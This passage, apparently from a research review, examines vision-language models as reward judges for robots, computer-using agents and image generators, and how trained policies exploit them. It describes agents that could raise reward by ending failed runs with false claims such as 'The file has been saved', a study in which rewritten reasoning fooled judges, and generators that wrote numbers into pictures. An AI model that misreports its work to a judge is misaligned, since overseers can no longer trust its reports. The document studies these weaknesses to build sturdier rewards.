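The progress model improved the policy on all four tasks. These results are stronger than the simulator results because most of the gains are large and people could see whether the drawer had opened.

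Experiments in which a policy imitates a fixed set of attempts provide less evidence about reward hacking, because the policy can't search for new poses that earn a high score. A poor reward model can still reduce success, though. In the drawer task, success fell from 47% to 18% when Qwen3-VL without robot training chose the examples, perhaps because it favoured attempts that only looked good.

### Results when other teams run the tests

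Robot reward models have done worse when other teams used them as baselines. Lee and colleagues reported successful policy training with RoboReward, but Gumbsch and colleagues found that it led to no meaningful success in Meta-World. They tried using its scores unchanged, rescaling them to between 0 and 1, and counting scores of 4 and 5 as success, but none of these methods worked consistently. They suspect that a model trained on videos of real robots doesn't transfer well to their simulator.

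*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison on 12 Meta-World tasks, using policies trained from scratch, without first imitating demonstrations. RoboReward, Robometer, Robo-Dopamine and a similar model called VLAC all did worse than the paper's own method on every task. Several did fairly well only on easy tasks such as closing a door or a drawer.

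Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation, arguing that VLMs are naturally better at answering questions about images than at producing precise numbers. A rough progress score may be enough to refine a policy that already works, but not to train one from scratch.

Neither explanation covers all the results. RoboReward also failed in the ManiSkill3 test, where the policy had already learned from demonstrations. When Liu and colleagues tried it on a real robot arm, where the gap between simulation and reality can't explain the failure, the success rate still didn't improve reliably. They report that RoboReward had trouble telling nearly successful attempts from successful ones there. This would be a problem in any of these settings, though the real-robot policies also started without much skill.

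Each of these papers proposes a competing method, and researchers usually know how to get the best results from their own. For most of the baselines, for example, Liu and colleagues compute a single score at the end of an episode and assign it to every step. This suits RoboReward, which scores whole episodes, but may underuse Robo-Dopamine, which estimates progress from one frame to another. *Large Reward Models* has not yet been tested by rival researchers in this way, as neither of the other two papers includes it.

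The baseline results also don't show that the policies hacked the rewards, because they include only success rates, without the matching reward curves. A low success rate could mean that the robot learned to stop just short of the goal and score 4 out of 5, or that the scores were too noisy for it to learn from. Assemble-Nut is more informative because Gumbsch and colleagues plotted both success and reward.

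### Comparing the result with a picture of success

In Liu and colleagues' own method, VLMeg, the VLM gives a yes-or-no verdict on one selected image. They first adapt a video generator to the task using three to five expert videos. At the start of each episode, the generator uses the first camera image to produce a video of the robot succeeding. A small network compares every real camera image with the later frames of this video. If no camera image reaches a similarity of 0.95, the attempt gets no success reward and the VLM isn't queried.

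Otherwise, VLMeg picks the real image that looks most like success. The VLM, GPT-5.5, receives this image, the first image of the episode, and the final frame of the generated video, and decides whether the task is complete.

Two small tests explain this design. In one, the VLM judged 20 images of a robot closing a tap. Half showed a closed tap. The other half showed the arm in the right position beside a tap that it hadn't touched. Without pictures for comparison, the VLM was right 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With a picture of the starting state and one of success, it was right every time. (Since 42% of 20 isn't a whole number, the first figure may be an average over repeated queries.)

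The other test used images in which the arm was far from its position in the expert video. The VLM accepted 20% of the closed taps and 20% of the open ones, so its verdicts did not indicate whether a tap was open or closed. It appears to have relied on the arm's position. A policy could easily exploit this error, since an arm can usually reach the right position without moving the object.

Liu and colleagues observed this problem in another part of their reward. VLMeg also gives the robot a bonus at every step, based only on how closely it visually matches the generated video, because successes are too rare at first to learn from. When they removed the VLM and kept this bonus, a robot could get high rewards by copying the expert's arm movements without completing the task. Giving the VLM's output too little weight had a similar effect in a tap-opening test, where the policy learned poorly.

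The full method beat all the baselines on the 12 simulated tasks and beat RoboReward on three real-robot tasks (closing a drawer, putting an apple on a plate and stacking cubes). A person could step in during training on the real robot, and needed to less often as the VLMeg policy improved.

These results don't show that yes-or-no verdicts are better than progress scores, because VLMeg differs from the baselines in other ways. It adds the bonus for following the video, and it uses GPT-5.5, which is far more capable than the small VLMs the baselines use. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with an open model of 8 billion parameters, VLMeg did much worse on all four tasks they tested.

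The method also relies on people to anticipate near misses, but a policy can discover ones that nobody has thought of. The prompt for pressing a button includes a warning that the button's post may get shorter before the button is fully down, and that this still counts as unfinished. The prompt for opening a door has a similar warning about a door that is only partly open.

Basing the reward on the most convincing image from an episode can also give a robot credit for a task that doesn't stay finished. For example, a robot could still earn the full reward if a cube rests on another for a moment and then falls off. But this method helps when the arm blocks the view at the end of an episode, and judging the last image instead led to weaker policies.

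### Asking the judge to be more certain

When the vision-language model in *VLAW* gave plain yes-or-no answers, it accepted 8 of the 18 failures in a hand-labelled sample and rejected 7 of the 22 successes. As a remedy, *VLAW* sets a threshold of 0.8 on the model's probability of "yes".

A stricter threshold usually means missing more successes, which is a serious problem if each attempt takes a minute on a real robot. This matters less for *VLAW* because most of its attempts take place inside a video generator, which predicts what the cameras would show after each movement. In each of two rounds, the robot's policy makes 500 of these simulated attempts per type of task. The VLM selects the successful ones, and the policy learns from them together with successful real attempts.

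When the reward comes from judging generated video, both the video and the verdict can be wrong. The researchers replayed recorded movements in the generator and compared the results with what had really happened. A generator trained further only on expert demonstrations showed success in 11 of 20 cases where the real robot had failed. Even a perfect judge of the video would reward those failures. Adding the robot's own attempts, including the failed ones, to the training data reduced these false successes to 1 in 20.

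The average success rate over five types of real task, such as stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard, rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% when the policy learned only from successful real attempts. The researchers didn't train a policy without the threshold, so it is unknown how much the threshold contributed to the improvement.

This was also an easier test of the threshold than using it as a live reward would be. The policy only copied attempts that the judge had already accepted, over two rounds. Under reinforcement learning, a policy could keep searching until it found a pose that the judge scored wrongly but with high confidence.

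### Adding cameras and movement

The 2017 robot's trick depended on a single viewpoint, so adding cameras is an obvious remedy. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated humanoids. Its method films some of the robot's attempts, each from one of four sides chosen at random, and a VLM scores how well each video matches the task description. A smaller model learns from these scores to rate the robot's posture directly. The method adds this rating to the simulator's own task reward, and the rating's influence fades as the robot's behaviour gets closer to its best-scoring attempts.

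When the robot had to sit on a chair, its score depended heavily on the camera used. It averaged 452 out of 1,000 with the camera behind it at 180° and 724 with one of the side cameras, which show the distance to the chair more clearly. With all four cameras, it scored 757.

Luo and colleagues report that going from one view to four added almost 100 points on running, sliding and sitting. Those gains match a comparison with the single camera at 90°, which wasn't the best one for any of the three tasks. Compared with the best single camera for each task, four views scored 77 points higher on sliding and 33 higher on sitting, but 126 lower on running. Each result is an average of three runs, and the scores often varied by more than 100 points. Using several cameras seems most useful when the best one isn't known in advance.

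A robot can also score well by repeating a single pose. Running consists of changing poses, but a reward based on single images is highest for the one pose that looks most like running. When Luo and colleagues added a CLIP reward of the kind that had taught a humanoid to kneel, the average running score fell from 648 to 15. They attribute this to the robot repeatedly returning to the best-matching pose. With a video-based reward, the score reached 749. On one balancing task, where the robot mostly has to hold still, the single-image reward did much better than the video reward, with 654 points against 300.

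In the sitting task, the VLM's ratings revealed a flaw in the hand-written reward. That reward was high for robots that leaned on the chair, sat on its edge or sat on one of its legs, apparently because they were close to the chair. The VLM rated these postures low.

Luo and colleagues always combine the VLM's rating with the simulator's reward, so they don't test whether using several cameras can stop a robot from exploiting the VLM when its rating is the only reward. Each video still comes from just one of the four cameras, so a hand that hides an empty grasp from the front could fool the VLM in about a quarter of the videos. The ratings from the other three views would have to outweigh those mistaken ratings.

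## Can a vision-language judge tell whether a computer-using agent has finished?

A computer-using agent operates ordinary software by looking at a screenshot, clicking or typing something, and repeating this with a new screenshot until it declares the task done or runs out of steps. For some tasks, a developer can write a script that inspects the computer afterwards, for instance by reading the file the agent was supposed to edit. But every task needs its own script, and a script can't check an old recording because the live computer is no longer there to inspect.

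People are too slow to judge every run an agent makes during training. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used roughly 800 hours of human work to label and check about a thousand runs. They estimate that even a modest amount of reinforcement learning needs about 50,000 verdicts. Developers therefore ask a VLM whether the agent succeeded and train the agent on the answer.

### What the judge receives

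Showing the judge only the last screenshot takes the least compute. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents on verdicts made this way. But the last screenshot doesn't always show whether the agent completed the task. If the task was to delete the second row of a table, it shows a shorter table but not which row was deleted. For this reason, the training system described in *ZeroGUI* (2025) gives the judge every screenshot.

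A judge can also receive the agent's own text, since most of these agents write down their reasoning before each action and finish with a message about what they have done. This text is much shorter than a hundred screenshots and often explains what the agent was trying to do. But if the agent is mistaken, its text can contain the same mistake.

Some facts don't appear in any of this material. In one run from *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark by the Youtu-Agent Team, an agent had to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes. It succeeded, but no screenshot showed the file size.

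### A thousand runs and 27 judges

Sun and colleagues used four platforms: live websites, Windows, Ubuntu (a version of Linux) and Android. They stocked the three operating systems with real files, user accounts and distracting content. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions, of which about 800 passed checks by other annotators. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted the tasks in runs of up to 100 steps.

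Three people independently labelled each run after going through every screenshot, and all three agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers discussed and settled the others. Discarding 109 runs with quality problems left 1,019, of which 440 were successes and 579 were failures. A run counted as a failure if the agent gave the right answer from memory without finding or checking it on the computer.

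The researchers then gave 27 VLMs the same job. Each judge received the instruction, the last five screenshots, and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions. The table shows results for eight of the judges, in percent. The two right-hand columns cover a harder subset.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Successes accepted (hard) | Failures accepted (hard) |
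|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 11.1 | 69.8 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 12.2 | 66.3 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9 | 90.2 | 13.8 | 61.6 | 38.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 97.5 | 19.7 | 90.7 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.8 | 95.2 | 21.4 | 91.9 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 7.8 | 30.2 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 96.8 | 31.0 | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1 | 99.8 | 40.1 | 100.0 | 91.8 |

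Most judges were too lenient. Across all 27 judges, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Accepting an unfinished task was the most common mistake for every judge and made up two thirds of all errors, even though the prompt included a warning that the agent's history might contain false claims of success. A few judges, such as GPT-5.2, were too strict.

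Qwen3-VL-8B, near the bottom of the table, is the model that Gumbsch and colleagues used to judge robots.

The harder subset contains 284 runs, mostly ones on which the human annotators had disagreed, and 70% of them are failures. The average judge was right 52% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 69.7%, the same score a judge would get by rejecting every run. That comparison slightly understates Opus's performance, because Opus accepted about 70% of the real successes. A better measure averages a judge's accuracy on successes with its accuracy on failures, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On this measure, Opus still scored 69.7%, but the average across all 27 judges was about 60%.

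Sun and colleagues chose the runs because they were difficult, so these figures don't predict how often a judge errs in ordinary use. The figures may be a better guide to its errors during training. A policy that learns from a judge's verdicts stops producing the failures the judge rejects, so its remaining failures tend to look like successes.

Long runs are another weak point. On OSWorld, an older benchmark with checking scripts, eight judges wrongly accepted 20% of failures in runs of up to 16 steps and 37% in longer ones. Sun and colleagues put this down to the last five screenshots, which can't confirm that a long task is complete. (The scripts make mistakes too, so some of these "errors" may be correct verdicts.)

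### The agent's account counts for more than the screen

Sun and colleagues varied the judge's input to find out what its verdicts depended on. Changing which screenshots it received shifted average accuracy by less than half a point. Varying the number of screenshots from 1 to 16 changed accuracy by two or three points, with no consistent trend. Removing the agent's text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of verdicts. Asking the judge the same question again, with some randomness in its output, reversed only 6% to 9%.

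Researchers conclude that vision-language judges accept many failures because they rely more on the agent's account of its work than on what the screen shows. In one example, the judge gave more weight to the agent's account than to the terminal window, where a required command never appeared.

The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Accuracy fell without the text, so the text helped more than it hurt. It was also the only record of everything before the last few screenshots, and much of it listed the agent's actions, which leave less room to overstate progress than its reasoning does. When the researchers removed the reasoning but kept the actions, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points and 11.6% of verdicts changed.

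*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests the link to false positives more directly. It rewrites only the agent's reasoning in recordings of web agents, leaving every screenshot and action unchanged. The rewritten reasoning described progress that had not happened, contradicted the screen or misdescribed the task. Judges then accepted many failed runs.

### Raising the reward by changing the account

A computer-using agent could mislead its judge with one sentence in its account of what it did, whereas a robot has to move its arm to mislead a camera. The policy produces this account the same way it produces clicks, so training can change the account too.

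Suppose an agent fails half of its tasks. The judge accepts 10% of the failures that end with "I could not confirm that the file was saved" and 40% of those that end with "The file has been saved." An agent that switches from the first ending to the second in every failed run raises its average reward by 0.15 without completing any more tasks. It may learn to do this before it learns to save the file, since the same sentence works for any task that involves saving.

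No published experiment appears to show a computer-using policy learning to do this. *Gaming the Judge* shows that the weakness exists but not that training leads a policy to exploit it, because researchers rewrote the accounts themselves. It is plausible that training would, since language models in arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues learned to begin wrong answers with a rewarded word. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) addresses a related problem in agents that call software tools and are scored by a text-only judge. An agent that is supposed to fix its code and retest it could simply run the same test several times, which looks like persistence. The system therefore adds automatic checks for such patterns, which can lower the reward but never raise it.

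A fairly simple direct test would be to train two copies of an agent, one with a judge that reads the agent's account and one with a judge that doesn't, and use scripts to measure how often each copy really succeeds.

*ZeroGUI* already withholds the agent's responses from the judge because false claims of success lead to false positives. But Sun and colleagues recommend keeping the full text when labelling runs for a reward model. They base this on accuracy over fixed recordings, where no agent was adjusting its text to suit the judge. In live training, keeping the agent's reasoning from the judge could be worth losing 1.8 points of accuracy.

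Other designs give the judge better evidence. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes ProRe, in which the judging model requests checks in the live environment and an agent carries them out. In SmartSnap, the agent learns to collect screenshots as evidence that it has finished. The judge then doesn't have to review the whole run, but the agent chooses what the judge sees. WebRL instead trains its reward model on runs from the current policy, so that the judge has examples of the policy's latest behaviour. According to the survey, keeping a judge reliable while a policy trains against it for a long time is still an open problem.

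### Judges that see only the screen

A judge can still be lenient when the text is withheld. *CUARewardBench* tested seven VLMs on 272 OSWorld runs that people had labelled, all shorter than 25 steps. The best judge, GLM-4.5V, was right about 80% of the time with one prompt and 82% with another. With the prompt from *ZeroGUI*, which asks for a description of each screenshot, it accepted 93% of the successes but also 29% of the failures. When the prompt also asked it to identify redundant steps and the first error, it accepted only 17% of the failures, but also only 77% of the successes.

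An analysis of 53 of GLM-4.5V's errors found that 36% came from faulty reasoning and 30% from misreading screenshots. In one run, the agent had to strike through a line of text but left out the last few characters, and the judge missed the error. Another 15% came from gaps in the model's knowledge of the software. An agent asked to enlarge the text magnified the whole screen instead, and the judge accepted this because it didn't account for Ubuntu's separate setting for text size.

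*CUARewardBench* also tried combining three verdicts, from two models and two prompts, and counting them only when they were unanimous. About 90% of the accepted runs were real successes, and 93% of the rejected runs were real failures. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that a majority vote among three top judges gained only about a point over the best one. Unlike a majority vote, a unanimous vote can leave a run undecided, and by *CUARewardBench*'s figures it did so for about a third of the runs. Training can discard those runs, but a policy could still drift towards failures that all three verdicts wrongly accept. *CUARewardBench* has not tested the method in training.

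In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that receives only the instruction and a video with one frame per step. Long, high-resolution videos use a lot of memory, so their method discards large plain areas and anything that hasn't changed since an earlier frame, but keeps small changes such as a newly opened menu.

Training also required failed runs, which are scarce in public data. The researchers made their own by taking successful recordings and having GPT-5.2 write a different instruction for each that would be plausible on the same screen. Each recording then counted as a failure to follow its new instruction.

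On 789 test videos, the paper's 8-billion-parameter model was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the best commercial model, Seed-2.0 Pro, and 75.0% for GPT-5.2. It still accepted about 18% of the failures. Its lead came from three groups of videos that included these artificial failures. In the remaining group, where agents had actually attempted the tasks, it scored 82.5%, the same as GPT-5.2 and below Seed-2.0 Pro's 85.1%. The artificial failures show the wrong task done properly, but a reward model used for training has to catch agents that nearly finish the right one.

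Song and colleagues also argue that video is better than a few screenshots, but their comparison doesn't establish that. They trained the video judge for this task but ran the other methods on models that hadn't been trained for it. The precision and recall figures also imply that the other methods were tested on about three successes for every failure on Mac and Windows, while the video judge was tested on equal numbers of each.

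### Training a cheaper judge

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the two judges that stayed both balanced and fairly accurate on the hard runs, cost about $86 and $45 respectively to judge all 1,019 runs. Sun and colleagues elsewhere put the Opus figure at about $100. They estimate that the 51,200 verdicts in their example of a modest training run would cost about $4,000 with Opus and $2,300 with GPT-5.5. That is a lot for a university group that needs many such training runs, though a large AI company could easily pay it.

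Sun and colleagues therefore trained two open judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B. They had several strong VLMs judge a large new collection of runs and kept only those with nearly unanimous verdicts. This produced almost 100,000 training examples without new human labeling. Mistakes shared by all the strong judges would remain in the data, and the researchers had found that judges tend to fail on the same runs.

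The models first learned to reproduce the agreed verdicts and the reasoning behind them. They then had a short round of reinforcement learning on about 3,100 further runs, most of which were failures that looked like successes. The table compares each model before and after training, in percent.

| Model | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Successes accepted (hard) | Failures accepted (hard) |
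|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9 | 40.1 | 97.7 | 85.9 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6 | 14.0 | 66.3 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 92.4 | 25.5 | 83.7 | 63.1 |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0 | 13.8 | 68.6 | 39.9 |

The smaller model improved most. Its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1% on the full set and from 39.4% to 60.2% on the hard runs. Much of the gain on the hard runs comes from rejecting more successful and failed runs alike, which raises accuracy because 70% of those runs are failures. The smaller model costs about $68 for the same 51,200 verdicts.

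The gap between how often the judge accepts successes and how often it accepts failures matters more for training. On the hard runs, this gap doubled from about 12 to 24 percentage points, compared with about 40 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sun and colleagues say the reinforcement learning stage barely improved the model's ability to tell success from failure and mainly made it stricter.

OS-Shepherd also caught more failures than general open models of its family on three older benchmarks. However, the researchers didn't train an agent on the verdicts of OS-Shepherd or any other judge in the study, so it is unknown how reliable the judges would remain if an agent learned from them.

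### Correcting the verdicts for known error rates

Sumyk and Kosovan trained agents using Qwen2-VL-7B as the judge, a small open model that received the instruction and the final screenshot. They tried to correct the judge's errors with arithmetic. They wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux, and set aside a third of them to measure how often the judge was wrong.

Let $e_{\text{FP}}$ be the share of failures that the judge accepts and $e_{\text{FN}}$ the share of successes it rejects. If the verdict $\tilde r$ is 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, the corrected reward is

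$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_{\text{FP}}}{1 - e_{\text{FP}} - e_{\text{FN}}}.$$

For example, if $e_{\text{FP}}$ is 10% and $e_{\text{FN}}$ is 20%, the denominator is 0.7. An accepted run gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. The average reward is then $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14=1$ for a real success and $0.1\times1.29-0.9\times0.14=0$ for a real failure, so the errors cancel out on average if the measured rates are right.

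The researchers trained UI-TARS, an existing computer-using agent, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. They trained either one agent for all three operating systems or a separate one for each. The table shows success rates in percent on three existing benchmarks.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
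| One agent, raw verdicts | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| One agent, corrected | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Separate agents, raw verdicts | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Separate agents, corrected | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

Separate agents trained on corrected rewards had an average success rate 12.6 percentage points higher than the untrained agent, and 5.1 points higher than separate agents trained on raw verdicts. Training on raw verdicts alone therefore raised the success rate by 7.5 points. The benchmarks measured success independently of the judge, so this is good evidence that even a small, imperfect judge can be used to improve an agent.

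The extra 5.1 points are harder to explain. If the error rates are constant, the average raw reward already rises with the policy's success rate, and the average corrected reward equals that rate, so both rewards rank policies in the same order. The correction only subtracts one constant from every verdict and multiplies the result by another. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a change makes no difference to this type of algorithm in expectation, though it can affect training in practice.

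Rescaling could help for reasons mostly unrelated to correcting errors. Larger rewards can act like a larger learning rate, unless the software rescales them again. PPO also compares each reward with a prediction. If that prediction starts near zero, a rejected run that earns 0 has almost no effect on the agent at first, while one that earns −0.14 discourages the actions that led to it.

The length of a run may matter too, because the method multiplies the final reward by $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, a rejected run would earn −0.13 after 10 steps but only −0.05 after 100. If runs vary in length, the correction favours longer ones, which does change the ranking of policies. This might stop an agent from giving up early, or just encourage it to prolong failed runs.

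The results also don't fit the theory well. Sumyk and Kosovan measured error rates separately for each operating system, so for an agent trained on one system, the correction is a single rescaling, which should change little. For an agent trained on all three, it could change how much each system counts in training. Yet the gain over raw verdicts was 5.1 points for the separate agents and only 1.6 for the shared one. They report no repeated runs or error bars, so chance could explain part of this. A useful control would apply the same formula with deliberately wrong error rates, since an agent that did just as well under those would show that the benefit came from the rescaling.

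The correction does not protect against reward hacking. The formula preserves order, so whatever the judge accepts most often still gets the highest average reward. Suppose the agent discovers that leaving a "Saved" message on the screen gets 90% of its failures accepted. With the error rates from the example, such a failure gets an average reward of $(0.9-0.1)/0.7\approx1.14$, compared with 1 for a real success. The raw verdicts have the same flaw, with average rewards of 0.9 for the failure and 0.8 for a real success.

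Sumyk and Kosovan recognise that error rates may shift as the agent improves, and suggest estimating them separately for different kinds of task. This could help if the judge is unreliable for a whole kind of task, such as spreadsheets. It wouldn't help with the "Saved" message unless someone measured the judge's errors on runs that end with it. It would be more practical to use fresh labels to decide when to stop training. People could regularly check a sample of the current agent's accepted runs, and developers could stop if a growing share were failures.

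## What do image generators learn from vision-language scores?

Most current text-to-image models generate a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model by reinforcement learning, treating the generator as the policy, each step as an action, and each picture as an episode. The generator receives a reward only at the end, when the finished picture is scored.

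An image generator controls every pixel that the reward model receives. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an early example of a generator exploiting this control. The prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and a VLM called LLaVA supplied the reward. The generator learned to add text that LLaVA read as the requested number, instead of drawing that many animals.

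### Where the scores come from

Developers mostly train on scores for attractiveness, for human preference, or for agreement with the prompt. These are some of the most common ones.

| Score | What it rates | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| HPS, PickScore | Human preference | CLIP, trained further on people's preferences between pictures |
| ImageReward | Human preference | The same idea, built on another VLM (BLIP) |
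| Aesthetic Score | Attractiveness | A small network that reads CLIP's image embedding and ignores the prompt |
| ORM | Agreement with the prompt | A VLM's probability for a particular answer |
| UnifiedReward | Quality and agreement | A VLM that outputs a score |
| GDino | Presence of the requested objects | An object detector guided by text |

All of them except GDino use a VLM or part of one. Some experiments instead train on results that a program can check, such as whether the letters on a painted sign match the prompt.

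### What each reward teaches

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Janus-Pro, an open image generator, on different rewards and compared the results. They used the versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained each copy for about 3,000 steps on HPS, GDino, ORM, or HPS and GDino together. During training, they also tracked several scores that weren't part of the reward.

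Each reward mainly improved the measures most like it. In the smaller model, HPS training raised aesthetic scores but lowered the scores for correct objects and agreement with the prompt. Training on GDino or ORM did roughly the reverse. The HPS run's scores started to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

The generated pictures show the same biases. HPS gives higher scores to pictures with striking colours, and the generator trained on it produced oversaturated pictures with less accurate objects. Generators trained on GDino or ORM produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle, and their pictures were less varied and less realistic.

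Every reward also produced structural artefacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair shared a prompt, but only one contained an artefact. The table shows how often each reward model scored the clean picture higher.

| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher |
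|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance. GDino and ORM usually favoured the clean picture when their scores differed, but they gave equal scores to more than 70% of the pairs. A warped tennis racket is still recognisable as a tennis racket, so training on GDino gives a generator little extra reward for straightening it.

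Combining HPS with GDino made training steadier and the gains more moderate and balanced. But the pictures remained oversaturated, because most of the improvement still came from HPS. The artefacts remained too, since a sum of two scores can't penalise a flaw that neither reliably detects. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a different generator, FLUX.1-dev. Adding a CLIP score to HPS reduced the oversaturation but didn't eliminate it.

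Adding rewards can also slow training on the main task. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to produce legible text in images, basing 80% of the reward on text accuracy and 10% each on Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. Its text accuracy improved much more slowly than that of a generator trained on a single reward with their own method.

### A reward for avoiding artefacts

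Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, asks a VLM (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no", relative to the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

The VLM needs no further training. An automatic search improves the question put to it, much as Demo2Reward rewrites instructions for robots. The search starts with about 200 labelled pictures and a simple question about unrealistic artefacts. One resulting question covers irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles.

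ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, an accuracy of 80%, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the next best. Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of their rewards and to T2I-R1, an existing method that combines four rewards. The table shows realism on the WISE benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
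|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| GDino | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Realism improved in all ten comparisons. The benchmark's overall score rose by much less, between 0.01 and 0.05, because 70% of it depends on agreement with the prompt. Aesthetic scores fell in most cases. For the smaller model trained on HPS, the aesthetic score dropped from 0.61 to 0.55, as one would expect if the pictures became less garish.

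In the smaller model, every reward raised realism, aesthetics and agreement with the prompt above their starting levels, so the original rewards did not always make pictures worse. In the larger model, HPS lowered both realism and agreement. By this benchmark, HPS training led to reward hacking only in the larger model, perhaps because the smaller one had more room for real improvement.

GPT-4o graded the benchmark, so an artefact that both GPT-4o and Qwen miss would not affect these figures. ArtifactReward also preferred the flawed picture in 39 pairs, and a generator could learn to produce more such pictures.

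### When tiny differences in score count as large ones

Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates several pictures from one prompt and compares their scores. For each picture it calculates an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is the picture's score, and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

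If three pictures score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages are about +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Scores of 0.801, 0.800 and 0.799 give the same advantages, because the gaps and the standard deviation are both 400 times smaller.

Pictures from the same prompt often look alike and get almost the same score. The remaining difference may come from a slight bias, for example towards brighter colours, but GRPO gives it as much weight as a real difference in quality. Wang and colleagues call this the "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. In their experiments with HPS, scores kept rising while the pictures collapsed into oversaturation at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the pictures gradually turned unnaturally dark. HPS scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward scores and led to hacking sooner, which fits this explanation.

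Their alternative, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with comparisons. A VLM called UnifiedReward-Think compares every pair among the eight pictures from a prompt, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The next table compares this method with training on scores. The first column of results is the percentage of requirements that the pictures met on the researchers' own benchmark, UniGenBench, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro. (Gemini agreed with the majority of five people on 83% of 400 sample checks.)

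| Training reward | Requirements met | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 61.3 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPS | 58.8 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| HPS and CLIP | 61.8 | 22.61 | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.6 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward, scores turned into win rates | 64.3 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

Pref-GRPO did best on every measure. Its largest gains over UnifiedReward scores were in rendering text (from 34% to 47%) and in prompts that require logical reasoning (from 32% to 44%). Its pictures also showed none of the oversaturation or darkening. PickScore and ImageReward, used as independent checks on quality, did not detect the problem with HPS. Both rose even though the pictures were oversaturated and met fewer requirements.

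Removing the illusory advantage may not be why the method works, because GRPO normalises win rates too. Scores of 0.801, 0.800 and 0.799 become win rates of 1, 0.5 and 0, which GRPO again turns into advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Win rates do limit the effect of outliers. If one picture in a group of eight scores well above seven almost identical ones, its advantage can reach about 2.65 with raw scores, but at most 1.53 with a strict ranking.

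Wang and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes by converting UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates. They report that this alone greatly reduced the darkening but added only 0.7 points to the benchmark result. Switching to a VLM that compares pictures directly added another 5.1 points, so most of the measured gain seems to come from better judgements.

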